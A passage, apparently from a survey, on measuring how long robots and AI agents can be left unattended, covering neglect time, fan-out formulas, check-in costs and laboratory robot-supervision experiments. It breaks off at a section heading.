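$A$ is the autonomy time, $C$ is the highest output quality the system can sustain, measured as the share of results that are correct, and $q$ is the required quality, which serves as the performance threshold. $H$ is the unpredictability, in bits, of the workflow's choices of route, tool calls and timing, and $\lambda$ is the quality lost per bit. The numerator is therefore the margin between the quality the system can deliver and the quality the supervisor requires. $\mu$ is the drift, the quality lost per unit of time as tasks or conditions change.

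The formula comes from a model in which quality declines at a constant average rate, with random ups and downs. The average time to reach the threshold is the starting distance from it divided by that rate. The randomness affects only how widely individual times vary around that average.

Azevedo works through a reconstructed software-delivery workflow of 2,400 items. Its highest sustainable quality is 0.86, the required quality is 0.75, and the deduction for unpredictability is 0.046, which leaves a margin of 0.064. With a drift of 0.012 per time unit, the autonomy time is about 5.3 units. Raising the required quality to 0.80 would cut it to about 1.2 units. At 0.82 the margin would be negative, so the system could not meet the standard even at the start.

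In simulations, autonomy time was almost exactly inversely proportional to drift over a hundredfold range. The log-log slope was −0.99, against a predicted −1. The formula overestimated autonomy time by about 20 percent, so a supervisor relying on it would return too late. Because the simulations shared the formula's assumptions, they test the algebra more than the behavior of real agents.

Azevedo distinguishes an agent's own accuracy from the quality of what the system delivers, and this distinction is likely to be useful even if the formula is not. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches and fixes 70 percent of its errors, 90 percent of the delivered work is correct. The agent could get much worse before anyone reading the final output noticed. A neglect time measured on delivered work therefore reflects the performance of both the agent and the reviewer, and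 if the reviewer is a person, someone was attending to the agent.

### What a check-in costs

These formulas predict when quality will have dropped, but not how much work the person will have to do on returning. In their sessions with eight participants, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly saw people check whether the result looked right and, if it did not, diagnose which step had gone wrong, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redid everything from that step on.

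They turned this into a model that chooses when to prompt the user. If all steps are alike and each is correct with probability $p$, the expected time for one check-in after $n$ steps is

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{\,m-1}(1-p)\left[\, m\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (n-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} \right].$$

Each term in the sum covers the case in which the first error is at step $m$. The user inspects $m$ steps to find it, explains the correction once, and waits for the agent to repeat that step and all later ones. The full model allows different values for each step and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the final step to find the check-ins with the lowest total time.

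Suppose each step is correct 90 percent of the time. If there is an error when the user checks in after ten steps, the user has to inspect 4.6 steps on average and the agent has to redo 6.4. After five steps, the figures are 2.8 and 3.2. Interaction time here grows with the length of the unattended stretch, so leaving an agent for twice as long may save the user less than half of the interaction time.

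Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did matching tasks, some with the scheduled check-ins and others with a single check at the end. The scheduled check-ins reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. Each confirmation took 38 percent less time because people had less to review.

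The benefit of intermediate check-ins depended on when the agent made the error, because an early mistake has the most later work built on it. Check-ins saved about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came midway, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

On average, participants spent 13 percent of the measured time confirming, 9 percent diagnosing and 78 percent waiting for the agent to execute its steps. The waiting is not interaction time in the robot researchers' sense. Zhou and colleagues count it as a burden on the user, whereas Olsen and Goodrich would want the user to do something else in the meantime. Since participants supervised one agent from start to finish, the study also leaves out the effort of returning to the agent after other work.

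### Clock time, steps, task time and actions

A limit on unattended work can be set in clock time, human task time, steps or consequential actions. A limit in clock time lets a person plan when to come back, but gives little indication of how much the agent has done. Human task time measures the amount of work, but only by how long a person would have taken to do it. Counting steps fits the way errors accumulate. When Mittal gave models all of a task's operations in a single prompt instead of one per turn, success fell with the number of operations at about the same rate, which suggests that the number of operations matters more than the number of turns. However, reading a file and deleting one each count as one step, even though their consequences differ. A limit on consequential actions would count only those that change something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending an email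 or making a payment.

The choice of unit matters most when agents work at different speeds. Suppose one agent takes 2 actions a minute and another takes 20, and each action does work that would take a person a minute. If both have a half-life of four hours of human task time, then after 20 minutes of real time the slower agent has an 89 percent chance of still being on course, and the faster one has a 31 percent chance.

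Now suppose the faster agent is also ten times as reliable per action, so that both have a neglect time of 20 minutes at 89 percent. They can still do very different amounts of damage:

| During 20 unattended minutes | Slower agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still being on course at the end | 89% | 89% |
| Actions taken | 40 | 400 |
| Actions taken after a silent failure at minute 10 | 20 | 200 |
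| Emails among those, if one action in ten is an email | 2 | 20 |

Speeding up an agent, even with its neglect time unchanged, multiplies what it can do before anyone learns that it has gone wrong.

### Average performance and rare, severe harm

A threshold on average performance counts failures but doesn't weight them by severity. For example, one agent might fail in 5 percent of its one-hour runs, wasting the hour each time. Another might fail in only 1 percent, but each failure destroys files that took 1,000 hours to produce. If the supervisor requires 99 percent reliability in unattended one-hour runs, only the second agent qualifies.

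Scoring runs by expected loss instead of success would correct the ranking. The first agent loses 0.05 hours per run on average and the second loses 10. Calculating expected loss requires somebody to put a number on every kind of harm, including those that nobody can repair. It also requires an estimate of how often each harm occurs, which takes many runs when the harm is rare. After 300 runs without a disaster, a supervisor can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 such runs, and the agent or its work may well change before then.

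Zhou and colleagues' model has the same limitation, because it counts only time. Its redo step assumes that someone can repeat the work, but repeating the work can't unsend an email to the wrong person or restore a permanently deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation, and requiring a check-in before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems to be. Similarly, users of Electric Elves could already forbid Friday to take particular actions, or require it to hand certain decisions to them, regardless of its cost-benefit calculation.

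Such rules require supervision before a particular action instead of after a length of time. They can prevent a severe silent failure by making the agent stop and ask first, but they can also make it look less autonomous. An agent that must ask before deleting any file may stop after five minutes, while the same agent without the rule might run for an hour and so seem more autonomous if neglect time is the only measure.

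## Laboratory measurements with robots

Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure a robot's neglect time. An experimenter can place the robot at a random spot, give it a random goal, and time how long it takes for its performance to fall below the threshold. The experimenter can also observe people using the robot and measure the time from each instruction until performance falls below the threshold or the user gives a new instruction.

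### Why timing the robot alone gave the wrong answer

Olsen and Wood first tried random placement, but the resulting neglect times did not fit the fan-out equation. When they reviewed videotapes of people using the robots, they found that the method consistently overestimated how long the robots ran unattended.

This was partly because users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. Users also often doubted that the robots could get around small obstacles, so they set nearer goals that they believed the robots could reach. A robot with a nearby goal soon needs a new one, even if it could have gone farther. Finally, users spent some time watching robots that were working well, and Olsen and Wood had no good measure of how much of a robot's running time overlapped with the user's attention.

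These behaviors all shorten the observed neglect time, but they don't all reflect badly on the robot or the user. A user who turns a robot away from a dead end is supervising it well, while one who breaks an easy route into five short stages may be wasting their own time. A log of instructions would look much the same in both cases, with a new command arriving while the robot was still moving.

Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which was easier to measure and fitted the equation better but no longer described the robot alone. They still used random placement, but only to confirm that their more intelligent robots could run longer without help.

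Observed neglect time also depends on how busy the operator is. Crandall and Cummings had 12 people supervise teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, and timed each robot from the end of one interaction until it reached its goal or the operator returned to it. These times were much longer in the larger teams. People with few robots had attention to spare, so they tended to micromanage, changing goals and routes whenever a robot seemed to behave erratically. Some of the difference arose because robots in the larger teams got goals deeper in the maze. Even so, the same robot software appeared more autonomous when its operator had less time to interfere.

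### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the fan-out equation in simulated mazes, where users had to get robots to touch every target as quickly as possible. There were three types of robot, all with the same controls: users dragged a marker to set each robot's goal. The "simple" robot drove straight towards the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot deflected off obstacles as long as it could keep getting closer to the marker, so dead ends still trapped it. The "plan" robot could see everything within a certain radius and worked out the shortest path to the best point in view, which let it avoid small dead ends but not large ones.

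In the first sessions, students worked alone for pay, and some collected their money without seriously trying. Videotapes showed that they could easily have kept more robots busy. Olsen and Wood then put eight people in a room with identical workstations and ran the trials as races, with cash prizes for the first three places. Fan-out was much higher and more uniform in the races, so the measured fan-out depended partly on how motivated the operators were.

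Task saturation, which occurs when a task cannot use as many robots as the person could control, also affected the early sessions. All the robots started in one corner, where they crowded each other, and users concentrated on the few in front instead of bringing up the rest. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved this but made the task somewhat less realistic. Mazes that were fully visible from the start also needed too few robots, because users only had to plan routes to known targets, so Olsen and Wood hid every area that no robot had visited for the races. Even in hidden mazes, the number of active robots rose gradually and then fell as users found the targets. A race average therefore includes periods when a shortage of useful work, rather than the user's attention, limited the number of active robots.

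In the first competition, obstacles filled 35 percent of the maze. Each of the eight people used 18 robots to find 10 targets. Each person ran two races with simple robots and three with each of the other types, for a total of 64 trials.

| Average | Simple robot | Bounce robot | Plan robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| Activity time | 4.36 | 7.82 | 14.42 |
| Interaction effort (computed) | 3.06 | 2.77 | 2.88 |

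Fan-out here is the average number of robots that were moving, and interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out. The efforts in the table differ slightly from average activity time divided by average fan-out, probably because Olsen and Wood calculated the ratio for each race and then averaged the results.

### What constant effort could prove

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they tested the equation by checking whether it gave the same interaction effort for all three robots. The robots had the same controls and worked in equally difficult mazes, so the computed effort should be the same if effort depends on the interface and the equation is right. Fan-out rose by a factor of 3.5 from the simple robot to the plan robot, while computed effort stayed within about 10 percent, and an analysis of variance found no statistically significant difference in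 effort.

The arithmetic makes this a narrower test than it first appears. Suppose a race lasts 600 seconds and the user gives 200 commands, each of which keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds on average. That makes 3,000 seconds of robot movement, so five robots are moving on average. Activity time divided by fan-out is 15/5, or 3 seconds, which is also the average time between commands. In general, for $N$ commands in a race of length $L$,

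$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{N \cdot AT}{L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{AT}{\text{fan-out}} = \frac{L}{N}.$$

Computed interaction effort is therefore the average gap between commands, whatever the user does during that gap. It equals interaction time only if the user is always busy with one of the robots. When a bored student daydreams, the gap lengthens and the interface seems to demand more effort. In the races, motivated people gave commands at about the same pace to three very different robots. A designer who knows that pace can use a new robot's activity time to predict its fan-out, provided the interface is the same.

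A non-significant difference is only weak evidence that the pace was constant, because a test with eight people can miss a sizable difference. In a second competition, with fewer obstacles, effort ranged from 2.69 to 3.38, a gap of 26 percent that was also not significant. Yet when a smaller screen raised effort by 25 or 26 percent for two of the robots, Olsen and Wood took the increase as evidence of a worse interface. A stronger test would have set in advance how large a difference would count against the equation, then shown that the true difference was smaller.

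Effort could also stay constant because two changes cancel out. More intelligent robots do some of the user's planning, which should shorten each interaction, but they also let the user run more robots, which should lengthen it. The races varied the robots' intelligence and their number at the same time.

### Fewer obstacles, a smaller screen and faster robots

The second competition repeated the first with obstacles in 22 percent of the maze instead of 35 percent. Activity time rose by 14 percent for the simple robot, 45 percent for the bounce robot and 68 percent for the plan robot, whose fan-out rose from 5.11 to 9.09. More capable robots gained more from the easier maze, so a single correction for difficulty would not accurately convert neglect times from one maze to another for all three robots.

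For the third competition, Olsen and Wood returned to the denser mazes and cut the display from 1600 by 1200 pixels to 800 by 600, so users had to scroll. Fan-out fell for every robot, to 1.12, 2.47 and 3.97, although the robots' software had not changed. Effort rose by 46 percent for the simple robot and by about 25 percent for the other two, and this time the simple robot differed significantly from both. The equation does not account for this difference, since all three robots still shared one interface.

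Olsen and Wood noticed that users with a fan-out close to 1 worked almost entirely with a single robot. They did little planning and spent most of their time entering commands. This explains why the interaction was different, but not why the computed effort went up, since less planning should shorten an interaction. Scrolling may have been a greater burden with a robot that needed so many commands. Another likely reason is that someone steering a single robot often has to wait for it to arrive, and the calculation counts the wait as effort.

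A fourth competition used the original screen and varied only the robots' speed. The last column of this table is fan-out multiplied by speed, which is the total distance the moving robots covered per unit of time.

| Robot | Speed | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Computed effort | Fan-out × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.21 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
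| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bounce | 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

At the highest speed, users could not keep even one simple robot moving all the time, and the computed effort jumped again. With the bounce robots, effort fell by 28 percent as speed rose and fan-out dropped. Olsen and Wood took this to suggest that people with fewer robots to monitor spend less time on each interaction, which they had expected. If so, interaction effort depends on the number of robots as well as on the interface.

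The speed results also support the warning that a slow robot can look more autonomous than it is. Slowing the bounce robot from a speed of 15 to 3 more than tripled its activity time and nearly tripled its fan-out, but the slow bounce robots together covered only a little over half the distance the fast ones did. For the simple robots, speed barely affected total distance. Distance is only a rough measure of search success, since robots can cover the same ground twice.

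### Forcing people to look away

In their 2005 paper, Crandall and colleagues had 40 student volunteers guide simulated robots through mazes. An operator could work with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer picked a random neglect period and did not let the operator return until it was over. Meanwhile, the operator had a secondary task, either guiding a second robot or doing two-digit sums. The experimenters recorded the robot's performance throughout, so they could plot how it declined during neglect and how it recovered when the operator came back.

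The students had no previous experience with the robots. Each did three ten-minute sessions, for a total of 120 sessions, using two of three control schemes. The joystick and waypoint markers worked much as they did in the group's 2001 control system. In the turn-by-turn scheme, the operator told the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turning left. Neglect periods were 10 to 60 seconds for the waypoint robots and 5 to 30 seconds for the turn-by-turn robots. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) gives a fuller account of the same experiment and adds that in the joystick sessions, operators instead drove for about ten seconds, did one sum and then drove again, because the robot stopped as soon as they let go of the joystick.

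Performance was the rate at which the robot reduced its distance to the goal, measured along the shortest route through the maze, divided by its top speed. A score of 1 meant full speed along the best route, 0 meant no net progress, and a negative score meant the robot was moving away from the goal. In mazes of moderate difficulty, waypoint robots were at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while the other two kinds were at or near zero.

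A robot that scored zero could still be moving. Crandall notes that a turn-by-turn robot behaved randomly once it had no valid instruction left, so on average it made no progress. An operator who glanced at the map could have seen it moving and assumed that all was well. The joystick robot had the same average score, but it had visibly stopped.

The curves also changed with the surroundings. Crandall rated each area's complexity from 0 to 1, based on its intersections and clutter. At a complexity of 0.2, the turn-by-turn robot's performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds. At 0.6, its performance started at about 0.42 and reached nearly zero in 12 seconds. The waypoint robot still had a positive average score after 60 seconds at every level of complexity. The ratings were imperfect, partly because they drew on how the robot moved, such as how often it changed direction. Two robots in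 the same corridor could therefore get slightly different ratings.

### What the operator still contributed

Because the computer chose when each neglect period ended, a nervous operator could not cut it short. The operator still decided what to tell the robot before leaving it, and when it was ready to be left. The waypoint robot did better largely because an operator could queue enough markers for a long trip, while the turn-by-turn robot accepted only one instruction at a time. Crandall suggested that the turn-by-turn scheme would improve if it accepted several commands at once. That would lengthen the robot's neglect time without making it better at avoiding obstacles.

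Distrust affected interaction time instead. As the mazes became more complex, turn-by-turn robots often failed to carry out their commands, and operators stayed longer to monitor them. Performance fell despite the extra attention. With waypoint robots, by contrast, average performance kept rising for a few seconds after operators left, because the robot had to turn to face its first marker before it could set off. Crandall took this as a sign that operators trusted the robot enough to leave without checking that it had started properly.

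The experiment also suggested how operators catch up when they return to a robot. With the turn-by-turn robot, performance recovered in much the same way after 10, 20 or 30 seconds of neglect, at least from the fifth second of the interaction. Crandall concluded that operators were relying on the display and not on their memory of the robot. However, the map stayed on the screen during the sums, with the robots' positions marked on it. Operators could still see a neglected robot, though they could not send it commands, so these interactions may have been shorter than they would be after a real absence.

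With waypoint robots, interactions averaged about the same length after 20 and 40 seconds of neglect, but were clearly longer after 60 seconds in all but the simplest mazes. According to Crandall, an operator who came back early often found the robot still following its markers and needed only a quick look. After a minute, the robot had more often reached its goal and needed a new route. Interaction time therefore depended on whether the queued instructions had run out, as well as on how long the operator took to understand the situation.

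With turn-by-turn robots in simple mazes, average performance peaked when the robot took up about half of the operator's time, and fell when it took up more. Reducing attention demand to 0.3 of the operator's time lowered performance only slightly, so a supervisor with other work to do would probably choose the lower demand.

### A real robot in a condemned building

Crandall and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot, leaving out the joystick. Eight college students drove the robot through a condemned building, where boxes served as clutter and maze walls, and played Tetris during the neglect periods. In the simulation, the waypoint scheme had been almost completely superior to the turn-by-turn scheme. With the real robot, the turn-by-turn scheme reached higher performance while the robot had the operator's attention, but the waypoint scheme maintained its performance better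 under neglect.

They attribute the change largely to localization, the robot's ability to work out where it is. The real robot lacked the exact position data that the simulated one always had, so a marker on the operator's map did not always correspond to the right spot in the building. The turn-by-turn robot only had to recognize the next intersection. This explanation is plausible, but the robot, the secondary task and the participants' experience had also changed. The eight students had driven the robot before with a similar interface, whereas the 40 participants in the simulation were beginners.

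Crandall had checked the simulator against reality before the main experiment. Four people did sums while driving a real robot, using both a plain joystick and one that helped them avoid obstacles. With the assisted joystick, they spent 57 percent of their time on the sums, compared with 38 percent with the plain one, and the robot's performance was 85 percent, compared with 63. Seven people then did the same in the simulator. The assisted joystick again gave better results, but by a smaller margin, with 72 percent of time on the sums against 64, and performance of 93 percent against 84. Crandall concluded that the simulator reproduced real trends but that its values should not be used for the real world.

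That caution was justified, and the follow-up in the building suggests that trends can also fail to carry over. The check had used only joystick driving, in which the operator steers by the camera picture and the robot doesn't need to know its position on a map. The check therefore could not have revealed a problem that affects only robots following a map.

### What the laboratory made easy

These experiments suggest that neglect time is not a property of the robot alone. Obstacles changed how long the same software could run, and a smaller screen changed how many copies of it a person could keep moving. Crandall and colleagues warn that their measurements apply only to the class of operators they tested, and recommend testing people with the same skills as the eventual users. Almost all participants were students, and most of those in the main experiment had no more than half an hour of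 measured practice. Experienced operators would probably know better when a robot needs help and when to leave it alone.

Olsen and Wood also point out that real robots crash, fall into holes and run into each other, which their simulated robots never did. They expected people to trust real robots less and give them shorter periods of activity, but thought the equation would still hold. Distrust was one reason random placement had overestimated neglect time, so the overestimate would presumably be larger with robots that can break.

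Measuring the curves takes a lot of data. Even with 120 sessions, Crandall had few observations at the extremes of complexity and had to smooth the results. To reduce the data needed, Crandall also tried estimating each curve from only three people, and the results usually stayed within 0.2 of the full study's. That was accurate enough to show which scheme was better, but not to determine when an operator should return. The curve for the turn-by-turn robot in simple mazes lasted only 30 seconds and fell by an average of 0.015 per second, so an error of 0.2 would move the neglect time by about 13 seconds.

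An average curve also doesn't show how much individual robots vary. In fairly simple mazes, a joystick robot that had received ten seconds of continuous attention was above 20 percent of capacity nearly 70 percent of the time and above 80 percent only about 30 percent of the time. Crandall and colleagues suggested that a future threshold might require 90 percent confidence that the robot would not fail, instead of a certain average performance. The required reliability on an AI agent's survival curve is the same kind of threshold. Crandall and colleagues did not measure neglect times this way, but they had already used average curves from 13 people to predict how well teams of three robots would perform.

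The longest neglect period was one minute, and the waypoint robot was still making progress at the end of it. The data are therefore not enough to determine that robot's neglect time at a low threshold. They also don't cover neglect lasting an hour, when instructions run out, conditions change and the operator forgets what the robot was doing.

Finally, the experimenters could measure performance at any moment. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving, which worked because their robots moved only when that brought them closer to the marker. However, a robot driving into a dead end would still have counted as active. Crandall avoided this problem by measuring distance along the shortest open route, so a robot's score fell as soon as it entered a dead end. This required a complete map of the maze. Crandall assumed that performance could be measured continuously and left other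 tasks to future work. Applying the method to an AI agent would similarly require a way to tell, at each step, how much work remains on the best route to an acceptable result.

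## Tests of how well the metrics predict supervision of several robots

If neglect time and interaction time work as intended, a designer can measure them on one robot and calculate how many such robots a person could supervise. Several research groups have tested this by having people supervise teams of robots and comparing the results with the predictions.

### Predicting a team of three from single robots

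In their 2005 paper, Crandall and colleagues used measurements from one group of people to predict how quickly a second group would finish a task with three robots. The first group consisted of 13 volunteers, aged from 13 to over 50, who had never driven the robots. They guided simulated robots to goals in mazes, using a map that showed only the areas a robot had already explored. Some robots used the turn-by-turn scheme. Others used a region-of-interest scheme, in which the operator placed a marker in the maze and the robot planned its own route there, making assumptions about unexplored areas.

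The computer again made people look away from each robot for set periods, which gave curves for performance during neglect and during attention. Crandall and colleagues then predicted the best total performance that one person's attention would allow for teams with zero, one, two or three turn-by-turn robots.

This gave a percentage of perfect performance, which Crandall and colleagues had to convert into a completion time. According to their 2003 account of the study, they divided the average distance one robot would have to travel by its predicted average speed. For example, a robot with a top speed of 30 inches per second and a predicted performance of 40 percent would average 12 inches per second.

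The second group had 24 people, or 23 according to the 2003 account. Each session ended when the team collected nine goals. In mazes with few dead ends, the predicted completion times were close to the observed ones, although the agreement was not statistically significant. In the most complex mazes, teams with two or three turn-by-turn robots finished much sooner than predicted.

The prediction assumed that the robots were independent. That was nearly true for the first group, because each robot had its own goal. In the team sessions, three goals were available at any time and any robot could collect any of them, so operators with too much to do stationed the robots in different parts of the maze. They ignored each robot until a goal appeared near it and worked with the others in the meantime. Crandall and colleagues compare this to a zone defense in sport.

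A robot waiting in its zone scores zero on the performance measure because it isn't getting closer to a goal, but waiting there may save a long trip later. If a new goal is 60 meters from a typical robot but only 20 meters from the nearest one, the team needs a third of the predicted travel. The time a robot could usefully be left alone therefore depended on where the other robots were, which tests of a single robot couldn't show.

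The prediction erred on the safe side, since a designer who trusted it would have given people too few robots. It underestimated the number because one robot could do another's job. If each robot had been the only one able to reach its goal, leaving it to wait would have delayed the task.

The predictions were still useful for choosing between teams. They ranked the four teams in almost the same order as the observed times did, with teams that had more region-of-interest robots generally finishing faster. The model was inaccurate when it predicted that two robots would do as well as three, so a designer could treat that prediction as a warning that the operator would be overloaded.

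### Time spent waiting for the operator

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued that the formula leaves out the time uncrewed aircraft spend waiting for the operator. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It also waits during the interaction, while the operator works out what to do. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness.

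They count waiting during an interaction as part of interaction time and add the rest to the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1, \qquad WT = WT_{\text{queue}} + WT_{\text{unnoticed}}.$$

For the robot with a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, the original formula gives a fan-out of 5. If the robot also waits 3 minutes each time it needs help, the corrected formula gives 3.5, and with a 5-minute wait it gives 3.

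The correction counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's work, even though an operator can help one aircraft while another waits. It is therefore more a penalty for delay than an accurate measure of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell say their formula gives a more realistic upper limit on how many aircraft a person can control, rather than an exact prediction.

In the test, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, while the operators changed the plans when events required it and, in most conditions, armed and fired the weapons. Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required new plans and one with 13.

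Each participant used one of four kinds of software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and the next as a colored timeline. Another version of the timeline highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended changes to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell recorded a wait as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. Typically, the operator forgot that an aircraft was circling over its target or let one fly into a danger area. Unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds of waiting during interactions and 35 seconds in queues. It made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones.

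Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The 36 percent drop came with the most automated version, so people missed things even when the software did most of the routine work. People had particular trouble with the version that recommended schedule changes, because they kept trying to perfect the future schedule, lost track of aircraft that needed attention immediately, and then faced long queues. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing.

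Unnoticed waiting is a form of detection delay. Operators took minutes to respond to these problems even though they were mostly visible on screen. A silent failure, which the display doesn't show, would presumably take longer to notice.

Robots may have to wait for help even when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from a single robot to estimate how much attention ten robots would need while practicing tasks. On a test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of human intervention. At that rate, ten robots would take up 31 percent of one operator's time. The figure for an easier task with a disk was 8.5 percent. The paper notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive together or how long robots can wait. If the ten test-tube robots called for help at random moments, about a quarter of the calls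 would come while the operator was already helping another robot.

### Predicting team sizes that nobody had tested

Crandall and Cummings varied the number of simulated robots to test whether measurements from one team size could predict results for the others. The robots fetched objects from a maze. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

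Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. Teams of six and eight collected about three more but lost more robots. Teams of four to six did best, so Crandall and Cummings took the true fan-out to be in that range.

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives the average interaction, neglect and waiting times in seconds. The last three columns of this table are derived from those times.

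| Robots in team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Share of time operator is busy | Fan-out, original formula | Fan-out, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 74% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 84% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 90% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 93% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The original formula's prediction of how many robots a person can manage depends on how many they supervised in the test. Times measured with pairs of robots give a prediction of about two, and times measured with teams of eight give about four. (For the pairs, Crandall and Cummings report a prediction of 2.45, although their times give 2.2.) The predictions rise because people with more robots left each one alone for longer.

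The waiting-time formula is much more consistent, because waiting grows along with neglect time and largely cancels its effect. But it always predicts fewer than two robots, although people did best with four to six. Much of the waiting in larger teams came from having more robots than the operator could serve promptly. Those robots still added to the total, despite each being idle for much of the session. A penalty for waiting makes sense for an aircraft that may fly into danger, but it is too severe for a robot that can stand safely in a corridor.

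Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance declined markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Here, operators exceeded that level even with two robots, and the best scores came when they were busy 84 to 90 percent of the time. Perhaps operators made more mistakes at these levels, but the extra robots more than made up for them.

Interaction time also didn't change as Olsen and Goodrich had expected. It fell slightly as teams grew, and operators took about 1.7 seconds to choose the next robot at every team size. The interface probably helped, because it showed a warning beside the button of any robot that had reached its goal or found an object. However, the choices got worse. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have served at each point, and found that operators picked that robot less often as teams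 grew, a decline that interaction time alone does not measure.

They also tried two other ways to predict fan-out. Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood had done, gave a fan-out of about four when people had eight robots, but lower numbers when they had fewer, because the count can't exceed the number of robots available. The performance-based method from the 2005 study predicted a fan-out of three from teams of two, four and eight robots, and five from teams of six. None of the four methods consistently predicted a fan-out in the observed range.

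Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation from measurements of how a robot's performance changed while it had attention, how it changed under neglect, and how the operator divided attention, including which robot the operator chose and how long the choice took. The simulation used the full spread of observed behavior instead of averages. They fitted it to data from one team size and ran it 10,000 times for each size they wanted to predict.

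The simulated teams followed the same trends as the real ones in objects collected and robots lost, though the predictions slightly underestimated the real teams' performance. Predictions became less accurate as the difference in size grew between the predicted team and the team that supplied the data, and those based on two-robot teams were the least accurate. Crandall and Cummings attribute this partly to people changing how they neglect robots and choose between them when they have more of them. They suggest measuring several team sizes, which would require larger studies. Until someone can predict how the operator's habits will change, it is safer to test a team close to the intended size.

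Some of the differences between participants' scores had little to do with supervising robots. People who took longer on average to find a city on the map tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.72. Crandall and Cummings therefore thought that help with the visual search would be an effective way to improve the teams. In this task, a designer could have increased the number of robots each person could supervise without making any robot able to run longer unattended.

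### False alarms, joint tasks and swarms

The formulas also assume that a robot needs help whenever the operator turns to it. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) studied humanoid soccer robots in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* and objected that fan-out ignores false alarms, which call the operator to a robot that doesn't need attention.

Suppose the robot with a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5 raises one false alarm in each cycle, and the operator takes a minute to see that nothing is wrong. The robot keeps working during the check, so the cycle is still 25 minutes long, but the robot now takes up 6 minutes of the operator's time instead of 5. Fan-out falls from 5 to about 4.2, so the operator can no longer fully serve a fifth robot.

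A designer can reduce unnoticed waiting by making a robot call for help at the first sign of trouble, but the robot will then also raise more false alarms. How readily it should call depends on how serious an unnoticed problem would be. Many false alarms may be acceptable to keep an aircraft out of a danger area, but only a few to keep a robot from standing idle.

When robots have to work together, such as two robots pushing a box, the time the operator needs for each robot separately doesn't include the work of coordinating them. Wang and Lewis called this extra demand on the operator's attention coordination demand. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* discusses a framework from Lewis and colleagues in which difficulty grows faster than linearly with the number of robots if the human has to coordinate them. One reason is that more pairs of robots can conflict. Four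 robots form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so an operator who must keep the robots in every pair out of each other's way has almost five times as many pairs to watch when the team doubles.

In the 2005 study, by contrast, people did better than predicted because their robots' tasks overlapped. Dependence between robots can therefore make the predicted fan-out too low when one robot can stand in for another, or too high when one can't proceed without another.

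Even the assumption that neglect lowers performance can fail for robot swarms. Sycara (2016) reported in a talk that delaying a command to a swarm may improve its performance, an effect that Sycara and colleagues call neglect benevolence. Suppose an operator tells a scattered swarm to gather and then to move north. If the second command comes too early, the robots may set off while still far apart, and some may lose contact with the rest. A short wait lets the swarm finish gathering.

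For such a swarm, the neglect curve rises before it falls. Neglect time still gives the latest moment at which the operator should return, but there is also an earliest one. Checking more often than necessary usually wastes only the supervisor's time, but a command sent while the swarm is still settling can also damage its work.

### What a robot can do and what its operator believes

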